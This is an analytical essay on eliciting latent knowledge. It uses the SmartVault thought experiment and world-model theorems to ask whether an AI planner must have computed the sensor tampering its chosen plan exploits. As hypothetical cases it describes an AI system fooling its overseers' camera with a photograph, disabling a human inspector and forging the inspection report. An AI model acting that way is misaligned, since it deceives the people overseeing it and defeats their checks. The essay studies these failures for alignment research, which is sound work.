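# Must a planner have computed the harms its plan exploits?

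## A vault, a predictor and a search for plans

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. It concerns systems that consider many possible plans, predict what their sensors would show after each one, and carry out the plan with the best-looking result. But sensors can show a good outcome that never happened. When a plan looked best for that reason, the people in charge would like to ask the system what is really going on, and they can get an honest answer only if the system has the information. One argument is that it must have the information, because it could hardly have picked a plan that works by fooling the sensors unless the fooling entered into its calculations somewhere. How far this argument holds depends on what "has the information" means and which part of the system one looks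 at.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets the problem in an imaginary building called the SmartVault. The paper was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment. Inside the vault, a diamond sits on a pedestal. The building is full of sensors and actuators (motors, locks and anything else a computer can move), and the right combination of these can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system does it.

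A plan is a sequence of actions that the system can carry out, here a list of actuator commands. The predictor is a learned model that takes a plan and the camera footage so far, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The score is a number for how good that predicted footage looks. People watch and judge predicted footage, and the score comes from another model that learns to predict their judgments. Search is the procedure that tries plans and keeps the one with the highest score. People judge footage rather than plans because many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, but anyone can check a video for a diamond.

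The footage so far is *o*, a plan is *a*, the predictor is *P* and the score is *S*. The search returns the plan *a* that maximizes *S*(*P*(*o*, *a*)), an expression with no term for the actual diamond.

Suppose a burglar is at the door and the search tries three plans (the numbers are invented). The first locks the door, but the predictor outputs footage of a forced lock and an empty pedestal, so the plan scores 0.05. The second drops a cage over the burglar, which saves the diamond but blocks part of the camera's view, so it scores 0.90. The third is four hundred commands long, and most of the commands mean nothing to a human reader. Together they let the burglar leave with the diamond while a mechanical arm slides a photograph of it in front of the lens. The predictor outputs clear footage of a diamond on a pedestal, so the plan scores 0.99 and the search keeps it.

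No part has malfunctioned. The predictor is right that the camera will show a diamond. The score is right that a person watching the footage would approve of it. The search is right to rank a plan scored 0.99 above one scored 0.90. Tampering means making the sensors show a good outcome that has not happened. It succeeds at the step from footage to score, because a real diamond and a picture of one produce the same pixels. A convincing fake on the pedestal would work as well, and the camera would not have to be altered.

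The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it. It may stop working once plans are sophisticated enough, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. A person sent in to check is one more sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates that person and writes the inspection report itself.

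### Asking the system

ARC's preferred remedy is to give the predictor a second output, called a reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The predictor has presumably done a good deal of computation to produce its footage, and the reporter would draw on that same computation. If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works. The reporter is hard to train because people can mark its answers only in cases where they know what happened, and two different kinds of reporter do equally well in those cases. A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal states indicate about the diamond, while a human simulator works out and reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ when the footage fools people, which is when the owner most needs the reporter. The problem of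 reliably getting the direct translator is called eliciting latent knowledge.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy that gives feedback on behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. They also define "latent" more precisely than ARC did, by making it relative to whoever asks the question. In one of their examples, a drone and its operator receive the same laser range readings, which the operator cannot interpret. Neither observes the shapes of the surrounding objects directly, but the drone may be able to guess them much better.

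All of this work is about getting a system to report information it already has. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world, so in their setting the beliefs exist by definition. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models to generalise to stronger oversight, introduces ELK by stating, only as a hypothesis, that a model carries "internal features that track ground truth". In ARC's main test case, too, the information is there by assumption. The predictor is a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by probabilities. If it predicts a diamond on camera because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must show up somewhere in the probabilities it has inferred. Christiano and colleagues expect a real predictor to be messier, perhaps relying partly on simple heuristics and correlations. They use the Bayes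 net because a training strategy ought to succeed at least there. That is a fair way to look for counterexamples, but it doesn't establish that a messy predictor contains the information.

### Three relations to a fact

A system has computed a fact when it has worked it out on this occasion and holds it in an internal state that later steps use. A chess program's record of the board is an example. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes a program with an instruction to update its stored position whenever the opponent moves. The program then chooses its own move from the stored position. If a memory error put a bishop on the wrong square, the program would play as though the bishop stood there.

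Other facts are merely entailed. They follow from what the system holds, but the system has not inferred them and its behaviour does not depend on them. Dennett's (1978) example in *Brainstorms* is that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. Nearly everyone would agree at once, but hardly anyone had thought of it before, and Dennett finds it implausible that people had computed it even unconsciously. The philosopher Gilbert Harman gives an arithmetical example. Someone may believe that 104 + 3 = 107 only in the sense that it follows obviously from their other beliefs, without the belief being a real state of the person that could cause anything. In both examples a question is enough to bring out the answer, but other entailed facts take far more work to derive. The prime factors of a six-hundred-digit number follow from the number and the rules of multiplication, yet asking someone who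 has both will usually not produce them.

A system can also track a fact implicitly, meaning that its behaviour depends reliably on the fact but no internal state stands for it. (Harman uses "implicit" differently, for the arithmetic case, where the sum makes no difference to what the person does.) The best-known illustration is again Dennett's, from his essay on Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, a 1975 book which held, roughly, that to believe something is to have a sentence of an inner code at work in one's head. The designer of a chess program had complained to Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark is useful to an opponent, who can usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contains many explicit representations, but none means anything like "get the queen out early", and the tendency emerges from code about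 other things.

Cummins took up the example and asked where the queen rule could be. The code might contain a general instruction to bring out the highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. If those circumstances tend to arise early, the program sets itself the goal of deploying the queen. That goal isn't in the code, but the program computes it while running, and Cummins puts the case aside as boring. He finds two other cases more interesting. In one, the program considers its pieces from the lowest-rated up and its scoring routine favours aggressive moves. Because few opening moves are aggressive, it keeps rejecting the lesser pieces and reaches the queen far too soon. In the other, the program fights for the centre with weak tactics, and good opponents force its queen out. Cummins also imagines a program that, unlike the one Dennett described, contains an explicit instruction to deploy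 the queen early. He denies that even this program believes in early deployment. The programmer held that belief, and the program executes the rule much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

An opponent might see much the same games in all of these cases, so even a regular pattern of play doesn't show whether the program has computed anything about deploying its queen.

Getting the queen out early is a habit, though, so a cricket gives a cleaner case of tracking a fact about the world. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, takes the example from the philosopher Andy Clark, who drew on Barbara Webb's research into how a female cricket finds a singing male. Her tracheal tube transmits the song frequency of her own species. Each burst of song makes her turn and move some way towards the source, and because the male repeats the song, she corrects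 her course as she goes. Her path changes if the male moves, so her behaviour depends on where he is, but she builds no map with his position on it. Clark thinks nothing here really deserves to be called an internal representation. Spitzer replies that anything that conveys information to a system is a representation of some sort, and calls this sort tacit. On either view, the cricket stores no position that an observer could read out.

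It is not always clear whether a program has computed a fact. Cummins describes a fault-finding program that checks a circuit's capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. While it checks the capacitors, it need not store a record that the power supply is fine, but an engineer who knew the code could tell from the instruction being run. One of ARC's informal criteria for when a model "knows" a fact is that some feature of its computation correlates robustly with the fact, and that this correlation is responsible for the model's better performance in training. A stored record could be such a feature, and perhaps a running instruction could too. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on human judgment of clear cases.

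### Which relation, and in which part

The four hundred commands in the vault resemble another of Cummins's examples, directions to his house that consist of left turns, right turns and a parked car to look out for. The directions lead to the house, but nobody could deduce its location from them without driving the route or tracing it on a map. Similarly, the commands alone imply nothing about a lens or a photograph. They result in a covered camera only when carried out in the building or in a model of it. The predictor plays the same role as the map, so it is the natural place to look for the fact that the diamond is gone.

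Every search has a proposer, the part that suggests which plans to try, and the photograph trick's dependence on a covered lens could also sit there. For simplicity ARC has the reader imagine brute force, but a more interesting search would use learned models to suggest plans and to guess which are promising, and ELK would then arise for each of those models. Dennett discusses a similar division in human invention. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, reflecting on where his ideas came from, thought that the unconscious generator of ideas either has discernment of its own or is an automaton that blindly tries all the combinations. A blind proposer would find the photograph trick by chance, but a learned one may suggest it because similar suggestions scored well before. The dependence on a covered lens could then be present in the proposer as a habit, like the queen's early exits. That habit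 would have come from training, the process that adjusted the models until they did well, so there would be no programmer to ask about it, as there was with the bare queen instruction.

When a plan scores better because of a harm, must the system have computed that harm, or is it enough that the system tracks it implicitly or holds information that entails it? And must this be true of the predictor, the proposer, or the training that produced them? Harms that don't affect the score are a separate matter. The answers matter for ELK. If the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, it has an internal state that a reporter could translate, though training a reporter to do so may be hard. If the fact is only implicit in a proposer's habits, there is no such state, and someone would have to study what the habits respond to and how they arose. If the fact is merely entailed by what the system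 holds, deriving it may take more computation than choosing the plan did.

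## The argument from success to knowledge

Christiano and colleagues make the argument in two sentences, and both times they put "know" in quotation marks. Intuitively, they write, the predictor "knows" that the camera is no longer showing the room. Otherwise it could not have predicted correctly what the camera would show instead. For the photograph trick, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The search chose the plan because its predicted footage got the highest score.
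2. The camera will show a diamond only because a photograph covers the lens. Without the photograph it would show an empty pedestal.
3. The prediction was right.
4. The prediction was not right by luck.
5. Therefore something in the predictor varied with whether the photograph would cover the lens, and this led to the prediction and so to the choice.
6. Therefore the predictor knew that the photograph would cover the lens.

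Christiano and colleagues infer step 6 directly from the premises, steps 1 to 4. Step 5 is weaker than step 6 because it asserts only a dependence, which might be no more than the cricket's dependence on the male's position. Getting from step 5 to step 6 takes a further assumption about what knowing is.

### The four premises

Premise 1 is true of the SmartVault because a high score is the only thing that gets a plan chosen there. It isn't true of every system that might tamper with a camera. A model-free agent learns which actions to take without first predicting what its sensors will show, so the premise doesn't apply to it. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say that the ELK problem carries over "almost verbatim" to such agents, provided they have learned some "knowledge" in training that helps them do well. That may be right about the problem, but it assumes the agent has the knowledge,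 and an argument that starts from a correct prediction can't show this if the agent never made such a prediction.

Premise 2 concerns the vault and what would have happened there otherwise. It fails if the plan covers the lens but also saves the diamond, since the camera would then have shown a diamond either way. Where the premise holds, there is some reason to think that producing the picture took a good deal of effort. Christiano and colleagues list ways in which people could look safe on camera without being safe: the images might not come from the camera, the people might be automata or trained actors, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. Any of these changes could make the footage look like almost anything, and it looks normal "only because someone somewhere did additional work." They also give the example of a chair that looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05. This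 is ordinarily because chairs generally stay as they are, but if someone swapped the chair in between, it is because that person took care to find a match.

Whatever does the additional work need not know about the fake. A person who swaps a chair surely does, but in the vault, the search could do the work by trying an enormous number of plans and rejecting every one whose predicted footage looked wrong. That takes computation, but no understanding of why the surviving plan works.

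Premises 3 and 4 should be read together, because premise 4 excludes lucky predictions. Suppose the predictor predicts footage of a diamond because it wrongly expects the door to hold, and a photograph of a diamond then happens to fall across the lens. The footage matches the prediction, but the photograph played no part in the prediction. Here, a prediction is not lucky if the predictor would also have been right about similar plans. The prediction for the plan that wins a search may not meet this condition, because a search for high scores also finds plans that score high by mistake.

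### From a correct prediction to a dependence

Suppose changing one of the four hundred commands makes the mechanical arm stop ten centimetres short of the lens. The burglar still gets away with the diamond, so the camera shows an empty pedestal. A predictor that is reliably right about both plans predicts an image of a diamond for the original plan and an image of an empty pedestal for the altered one. Its two computations must differ somewhere, and that difference corresponds to whether the photograph covers the lens. The difference also determines which plan gets the high score, so step 5 follows from the premises.

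Step 5 follows rather easily, though, because the predictor receives the plan as input and the two plans already differ by a command. Something in the predictor therefore varies with the tampering before the predictor has computed anything. To be interesting, step 5 must be about what happens between input and output, where the predictor turns a small difference in commands into a large difference in footage.

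The comparison also leaves out the case the owner cares about most, which is telling the photograph from a real diamond. It compares the photograph with an empty pedestal, and an accurate predictor must treat those differently because they look different on camera. But the predictor outputs the same footage for the photograph and the diamond, and nothing so far shows that it must treat them differently. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes seriously the possibility that it might not, using the analogy of a test for prime numbers that a few composite numbers also pass.

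The same essay still gives a reason to expect a difference. In training, the predictor outputs coherent footage because it predicts that the sensors will reflect a coherent world. When someone tampers, the footage is coherent because someone designed the fiction to be coherent. These look like two mechanisms, and the Alignment Research Center hopes to detect which is at work by examining the predictor's internal behaviour. That there are two mechanisms is a plausible guess about how predictors work, but it doesn't follow from the prediction being right.

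Part of the trouble is the word "because". Premise 2 uses it about the vault, where the photograph causes the footage, but step 6 needs it to apply to the predictor, where an inference about the photograph causes the prediction. Christiano (2022), in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, gives two kinds of explanation for a model's predictions. The teleological explanation is that its developers trained it to match reality, and reality has these patterns. The mechanistic explanation starts from the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and traces how they turn this input into this output. Christiano thinks that once the weights are known, it should be possible to explain the behaviour without mentioning training.

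If the plan is to cover the camera lens, the teleological explanation alone can account for a correct prediction. If earlier footage included many covered lenses, training may have shaped the weights so that commands of a certain kind produce a picture of a diamond. The predictor is then right because of facts about lenses, but those facts affected it only through past training. This explanation gets weaker as the plan gets stranger. The predictor has no stored answer for four hundred commands that nobody has tried together, so it has to get from the commands to the footage somehow. It is hard to say how strange the winning plan would be. Christiano and colleagues note that developers may have to train the predictor in stages on increasingly sophisticated plans, in which case it may already have seen a lot of sophisticated tampering in training.

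### The Bayes net test case

Step 6 looks safest in Christiano and colleagues' test case, where the predictor is a Bayes net. Each node stands for a variable, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a certain wire. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. To make a prediction, the predictor fixes the nodes for the plan and the footage so far. It then infers a joint probability distribution over all the other nodes and reads off the probabilities for the footage to come.

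One of their appendices illustrates this with numbers. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. Some plans have an innocent-looking property, X, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera. The predictor has learned this, and when a plan has property X it assigns a probability of 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence of the diamond. The chance that the diamond will look safe is therefore about 50%. A person who sees no significance in X would assign only 1% to tampering, and so would expect the diamond to look safe about 2% of the time.

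In this net, nearly all of the predictor's 50% comes from the probability of tampering. In that sense, what the predictor has inferred must include the tampering. This can't be deduced from the 50% figure alone. Someone who knew only that figure and reasoned with the ordinary person's probabilities would split it evenly and conclude that tampering and a successful defence were each 25% likely.

A different net could have an arrow running directly from X to the footage and no node for tampering. It could have learned from past cases that when a plan has property X, the diamond looks safe half the time. This net would also output 50%, but its distribution would contain nothing about tampering. Christiano and colleagues exclude such a net. They claim that the tampering must be reflected *if* the model predicts a diamond because the robber will tamper, and that "because" is already the one about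 the predictor. This is a proper condition on a test case, but it means that the test case can't be used as evidence for step 6.

The direct arrow gets less convincing as the predictor has more to predict. In another of their examples, the robber puts up a fake screen, which rips long after the theft. To get the whole video right, the predictor has to output a diamond for some time and then a torn screen with no diamond behind it. It is hard to see how it could do that for many different screens and accidents without keeping track, somewhere, of a screen and a missing diamond. Several theorems about world models make this idea precise for agents that can do enough different things.

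Even a predictor that models the world in full detail may have no internal state that represents the fact in question. Christiano and colleagues give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. People in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1000-by-1000 block, and they explain the changing totals by imagining objects, including one that drifts diagonally. The predictor keeps a probability distribution over complete histories of the cells, discards the histories that conflict with the observed totals, and predicts from the rest, without representing any objects.

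The honest answer to whether a diagonal drifter is at a certain place is the total probability of all the histories that have the right pattern of cells there. The predictor has never added up those probabilities, but its predictions still depend on the drifter, because the drifter's cells change the totals it predicts as they move. So the predictor has computed the cells and implicitly tracks the object. Anyone who knew the pattern could work out the answer, and the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* proposes to locate such structures by searching for the reason behind particular correlations in a model's output. For large objects, however, the pattern can take more effort to specify than the people's own rules about how objects behave.

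### What counts as knowing

Step 6 could still hold if knowing requires only a reliable dependence. Christiano and colleagues offer seven informal signs that a model knew another answer was better than the one it gave. Four ensure that the case is clear: the question is unambiguously about something in the world, the two answers are very different, people roughly understand the observable effects of the thing being asked about, and the AI understands how people use the words. The fifth is that the fact matters to the model's loss, which measures how badly it does in training. If the fact had been different, different outputs would have done well.

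The last two are about how the model works. The sixth, mentioned earlier, is that some feature of the computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and that this correlation causes the low loss. The seventh is that, on this particular input, the same feature causes the model's output to get a much lower loss than it would have got if the answer the model gave had been the better one.

In the vault, the relevant fact is that a photograph will cover the lens. The predictor predicts footage of a diamond, the camera shows one, and the loss is low. If the arm had jammed, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal, and the same prediction would have had a high loss. The seventh sign is present if the predictor succeeded because of a feature that generally goes with covered lenses, and not by a lucky guess. Together the two signs are a more careful version of step 5, the first for the predictor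 in general and the second for this plan.

Neither sign requires an internal state that stands for the covered lens. Suppose a predictor has two routines, one that draws the room from a list of the objects in it and one that copies earlier frames forward. A learned switch selects the routine based on certain patterns in the commands to the arm. Training produced the switch because copying gives the right pixels whenever a photograph of the room hangs in front of the camera. The choice of routine then correlates robustly with whether the lens is covered, and the correlation lowers the loss, both in general and on the plan with four hundred commands, so both signs are present. But the predictor has no record that the lens is covered, and no later step checks for one. Similarly, Cummins's fault-finding program need not record that the power supply is fine.

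An engineer who understood the switch could use it to detect tampering, and perhaps a reporter could learn to do so. How well this would work depends on what else triggers the switch. If the predictor also copies frames when nothing is moving in an undisturbed room, a running copy routine is poor evidence of a photograph. The sixth sign requires a robust correlation, but the correlation between the switch and tampering might be robust over the training data and still be useless to the owner.

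Christiano and colleagues say that the signs are not necessary for knowledge, and that they can imagine a case where all seven are present and the model still didn't really know. If "knew" in step 6 means only that the signs are present, step 6 adds little to step 5 and is about as well supported. If "knew" means that the predictor computed the fact, the two-routine predictor is a counterexample.

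Ramana Kumar raised a related worry in the comments on Christiano's 2022 essay. Christiano had suggested that a predictor doesn't know about anything unusual if every explanation of its normal behaviour also covers the new case. Kumar said this looked like defining "the predictor knows P" as there being a suitable explanation of its outputs that starts from P, and then declaring the problem solved. Christiano answered that "know" has an intuitive meaning before anyone formalises it, so people can look for cases where the proposal disagrees with their intuition. He also called the word "just an intuitive waypoint", which he would drop if it caused confusion. He ultimately cares whether training could produce a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with its sensors while no explanation of the right kind separates this from its normal behaviour. That is a reasonable way to run a research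 programme, but it requires demonstrating the separation, which a successful plan doesn't do.

The argument is nearly trivial if knowledge is only the ability to predict observations. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Abram Demski points out that some mathematical theories of ideal learning, such as Solomonoff's theory of induction, treat knowledge this way. Their hypotheses are black boxes, and so is the predictor in ELK, since we are told only that it predicts well. On this view, the predictor in the vault example knows that the camera will show a diamond, but the owner could already see that from the predicted footage.

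### The predictor and the proposer

All six steps are about the predictor. Whether they also hold for whatever came up with the plan is a separate question, and in the simplest design they do not. Replying to another comment on his essay, Christiano described brute-force search as "literally selecting actions by looping over each possible action" and predicting the consequences. Such a loop has to store only the best plan so far and its score, replacing both when a new plan scores higher. At the end it holds four hundred commands and the number 0.99, and it would hold a similar number if the diamond were safe. The search as a whole has found a plan that depends on a covered lens, but the part that suggested the plan was only going through a list.

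A human proposer, by contrast, can know the crucial fact first and derive the plan from it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the SmartVault and tries to fool an observer. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds that the operator has used none of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with anything.

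The predictor has to work in the other direction, from the commands to the footage. According to a footnote in the same paper, a predictor that correctly predicts the video will look fine after such a hack must have identified the vulnerability that the operator used. By its own account, the footnote omits some subtleties. The claim looks too strong as stated. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor needs to represent how the commands affect the picture, and it might have learned this from earlier cases without representing any flaw in the software. The operator's knowledge and the predictor's may therefore be rather different even when both are right about what the camera will show.

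The next footnote describes a proposer with no such knowledge. The plan exploits a fact about transistors unknown to human science, and corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. Christiano and colleagues remark that a human operator who hit on this plan would probably do so by chance, and would be as surprised as the observer.

Distinguishing the two claims might have a practical use. The Alignment Research Center considers making the sensors so robust that random actions would hardly ever defeat them. A predictor that couldn't tell a photograph from a diamond would then do no harm on its own. Harm would also require a proposer whose suggestions were more likely than random actions to involve tampering, and such a proposer might have to distinguish tampering from doing the job properly, even if the predictor did not. The essay expresses doubt about this last step.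 If a predictor can foresee success without distinguishing the mechanisms, a proposer might also be able to suggest successful plans without distinguishing them. But this does not obviously follow, and the example of the prime-number test is hard to adapt to a proposer.

A proposer could also build another agent and leave the tampering to it. This plan seems to need very little insight, since the proposer would not have to think of a photograph or a lens. But the new agent would have to come up with the trick, so the question of what a proposer must know applies to that agent too.

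## What theorems say a capable agent must encode

The plan with four hundred commands is one success at one task, whereas the theorems closest to the argument assume an agent that does well across a range of situations or goals. They conclude that the agent's behaviour, taken as a whole, contains a model of its world. They are therefore the obvious place to look for a way to get from step 5, which is about dependence, to step 6, which is about knowledge.

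### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results, usually quoted by its title, is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes under control, such as an airport control tower. The system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same thing happens every time.

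Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes makes one fixed response to each state of the system. To see why, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Making the response that leads to the more common outcome slightly more often would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower their entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. Every response an optimal regulator makes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. They call the result a model because the regulator's actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping".

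Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thinks the theorem's original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a maths paper. The proof gives the regulator the state of the system directly, so a regulator that copies its input to its output counts as a model. So does one that ignores its input and always does the same thing. Wentworth shows that the proof also works if the regulator gets only data from which the state could be worked out. Even then, the regulator only has to be equivalent to one that works out the state and then responds to it, and need not work out the state itself.

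The theorem does not help with the vault case. If the system uses the photograph trick every night, the footage always shows a diamond, so its entropy is zero. The system is then a perfect regulator of the footage, and its unvarying response is a model of the vault by Conant and Ashby's definition.

Wentworth's repair gets much closer to what step 6 needs. His regulator receives information in two batches. It must select what to store from the first batch before the second determines which of many decision problems, or "games", it faces. It must choose optimally in every game while storing as little as possible. Suppose also that whenever two possible first batches imply different probabilities for the system's states, the best choice differs in at least one game. Then the stored information must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the first batch. Later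 steps use this internal state, so the regulator has computed something about the system.

The agent has to remember so much because it doesn't know which game is coming. In the vault, the only game is to make the footage look good. If nothing in that game ever depends on the difference between a photograph and a diamond, the smallest sufficient memory leaves that distinction out. The screen that rips long after the theft would be a reason to keep the distinction, since the later footage then depends on what is behind the screen.

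### Adapting to every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, present their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets whose arrows stand for causes, with added nodes for the agent's decision and its utility, the number that measures how well it did. A distributional shift is an intervention on the environment, such as forcing a variable to take a certain value. Their example of an agent that has to cope with shifts is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to find out what it has changed.

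Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best possible decision under every such shift, and every random mixture of shifts, its decisions determine the causal model of everything upstream of its utility, including both the arrows and the probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the probabilities recovered from its decisions are slightly off, and some weak causal links may be missing. For small shortfalls, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall.

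An invented example shows how decisions can reveal a probability. Each night a system bets on whether a burglar will come, and its utility is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Burglars come on 30% of nights, so it bets that none will come. Now suppose that with probability *f* somebody sends a burglar regardless. The chance of a burglar rises to *f* + 0.3(1 − *f*), which passes one half when *f* is 2/7, or about 29%. An optimal system that is told *f* changes its bet at that point. Anyone who sees where the bet changes can solve for the 30%, although the system never output that figure.

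The full proof uses switching points like this one, found under mixtures of interventions on all the variables. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives an intuitive explanation of why the result extends to variables far upstream of the utility. To keep its utility high under any disturbance, an agent has to account for whatever directly affects the utility, then for whatever affects those things, and so on.

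The theorem applies only if the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. Even then, it holds for "almost all" environments, which means that the exceptions have probability zero if the environment's probabilities are drawn at random. That is less reassuring in a vault, where a good fake is a finely tuned coincidence that someone arranged. The task must also be unmediated, meaning that the decision may not affect the utility by changing the environment, so the theorem covers placing a bet but not moving a mechanical arm.

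So the theorem doesn't apply to the system that operates the vault, but it may apply to the predictor. Richens and Everitt give prediction as an example of an unmediated task, and outputting predicted footage doesn't affect the real vault. If the predictor's utility is its accuracy, everything that can affect the footage is upstream of that utility. This includes the arm, the lens, the photograph and the diamond, whose position affects the footage whenever the lens is clear. A predictor that stayed accurate under every shift would have to encode how all of these are connected. The net with an arrow running directly from property X to the footage would not stay accurate, because it would still predict the effects of tampering when its input specified that the camera could no longer be tampered with.

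However, ordinary training doesn't include this test. The theorem's shifts include forcing any variable to any value, so the agent has to accept inputs such as "the lens stays clear whatever the arm does". The vault's predictor accepts only plans and earlier footage, and developers can check it only on changes that a plan or an earlier scene can cause. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, though less than the full model.

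The restriction to unmediated tasks looks less important now. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that moves around a plant and uses tools. It also applies the result to sequences of decisions where the agent sees only part of the state. Friedl and colleagues describe this as a partial generalisation. The result still requires an agent that adapts to distribution shifts.

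### Reaching many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. The cricket fits this view well, but it has one goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues ask what follows if an agent can pursue a great many goals in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, and the agent always sees which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A world model is a set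 of estimates of the transition probabilities. If *p* is the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, the agent's behaviour determines an estimate whose error is at most

√[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose a command to the mechanical arm covers the lens 20% of the time, and the agent handles goals up to depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.2. Then 2*p*(1 − *p*) is 0.32 and the denominator is 100 × 0.8 = 80, so the error is at most the square root of 0.004, about 0.063. The estimate lies between roughly 14% and 26%. To halve the error bound, the agent would have to handle goals about four times as deep. If the command covered the lens only 1% of the time, the bound would be about 0.016, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent this good could have learned nothing about an event that rare.

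The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two goals. The agent must give the arm command 100 times, returning to the starting position each time, and can aim for the lens to be covered either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Its first action commits it to one goal. The better bet is "more than *r*" when *r* is 5 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 60. An optimal agent switches when *r* reaches 20, the median number of times the lens is covered, which gives an estimated probability of 20 out of 100. A less than optimal agent may switch somewhat early or late, so the estimate's error depends on δ.

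Richens and colleagues also tried a version of this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But the average error of the recovered model was low, and it fell at about the rate the bound would suggest as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Short-sighted agents, whose goals must all be reached immediately after their first action, are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour by such an agent puts no useful bound on any transition probability. An agent choosing between two commands to get the lens covered at the next step needs to know only which is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether their chances of success are 20% and 10% or 90% and 1%.

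Whether the vault's system is short-sighted in this sense depends on what counts as an action. The search compares whole plans. If a plan is a single action and the footage is its immediate result, the system is short-sighted. If each of the four hundred commands is a separate action, the system plans far ahead, but it has only one goal, and the theorem applies only to agents that can be given many.

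Premise 2 is that the camera will show a diamond *because* a photograph covers the lens. Even exact transition probabilities can leave out this causal relation. If the lens is covered and the picture changes within the same time step, the probabilities record that these happen together but not which causes which. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals.

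### When the agent cannot see the state

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world at every step, which would already settle the question about the diamond. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption and also allows the agent to act at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between "at most *r*" and "more than *r*" would achieve at least half the best possible chance of success whatever the probabilities were, so its choices would reveal nothing about them. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, each with at most two sequences to choose from.

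The extension sounds like just what the vault needs, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive and explains how it can be true. The goals in the proof are about the real state of the world, whether or not the agent can see it. To do as well as possible, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves around at random until it has made enough attempts. It may succeed without ever finding out that it has. (With no penalty for slowness, random movement is as good as any other kind. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false.)

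The conclusion changes if the goals are about what the agent observes. Cifuentes points out that an optimal agent then need not know the underlying world. For instance, if all states look the same, transitions between them don't affect whether the agent succeeds. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities can still be recovered from such an agent.

This is the open problem that matters for the vault, because the vault's score depends on footage. The camera records some of what happens, so an agent that could produce any footage on request would have to encode a good deal about what produces it. But it would not obviously have to encode differences that the camera never records.

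### Beliefs that come with the framework

Friedl and colleagues prove the result closest to step 6 in the course of proving their impossibility theorem. They too use causal influence diagrams, and they call an agent robustly capable if it behaves optimally under every distributional shift. They define an honest answer as the value that the agent's causal model makes most probable given its observations. If those observations are enough, in principle, to determine the correct answer, then beyond some level of capability the agent's best guess is always right.

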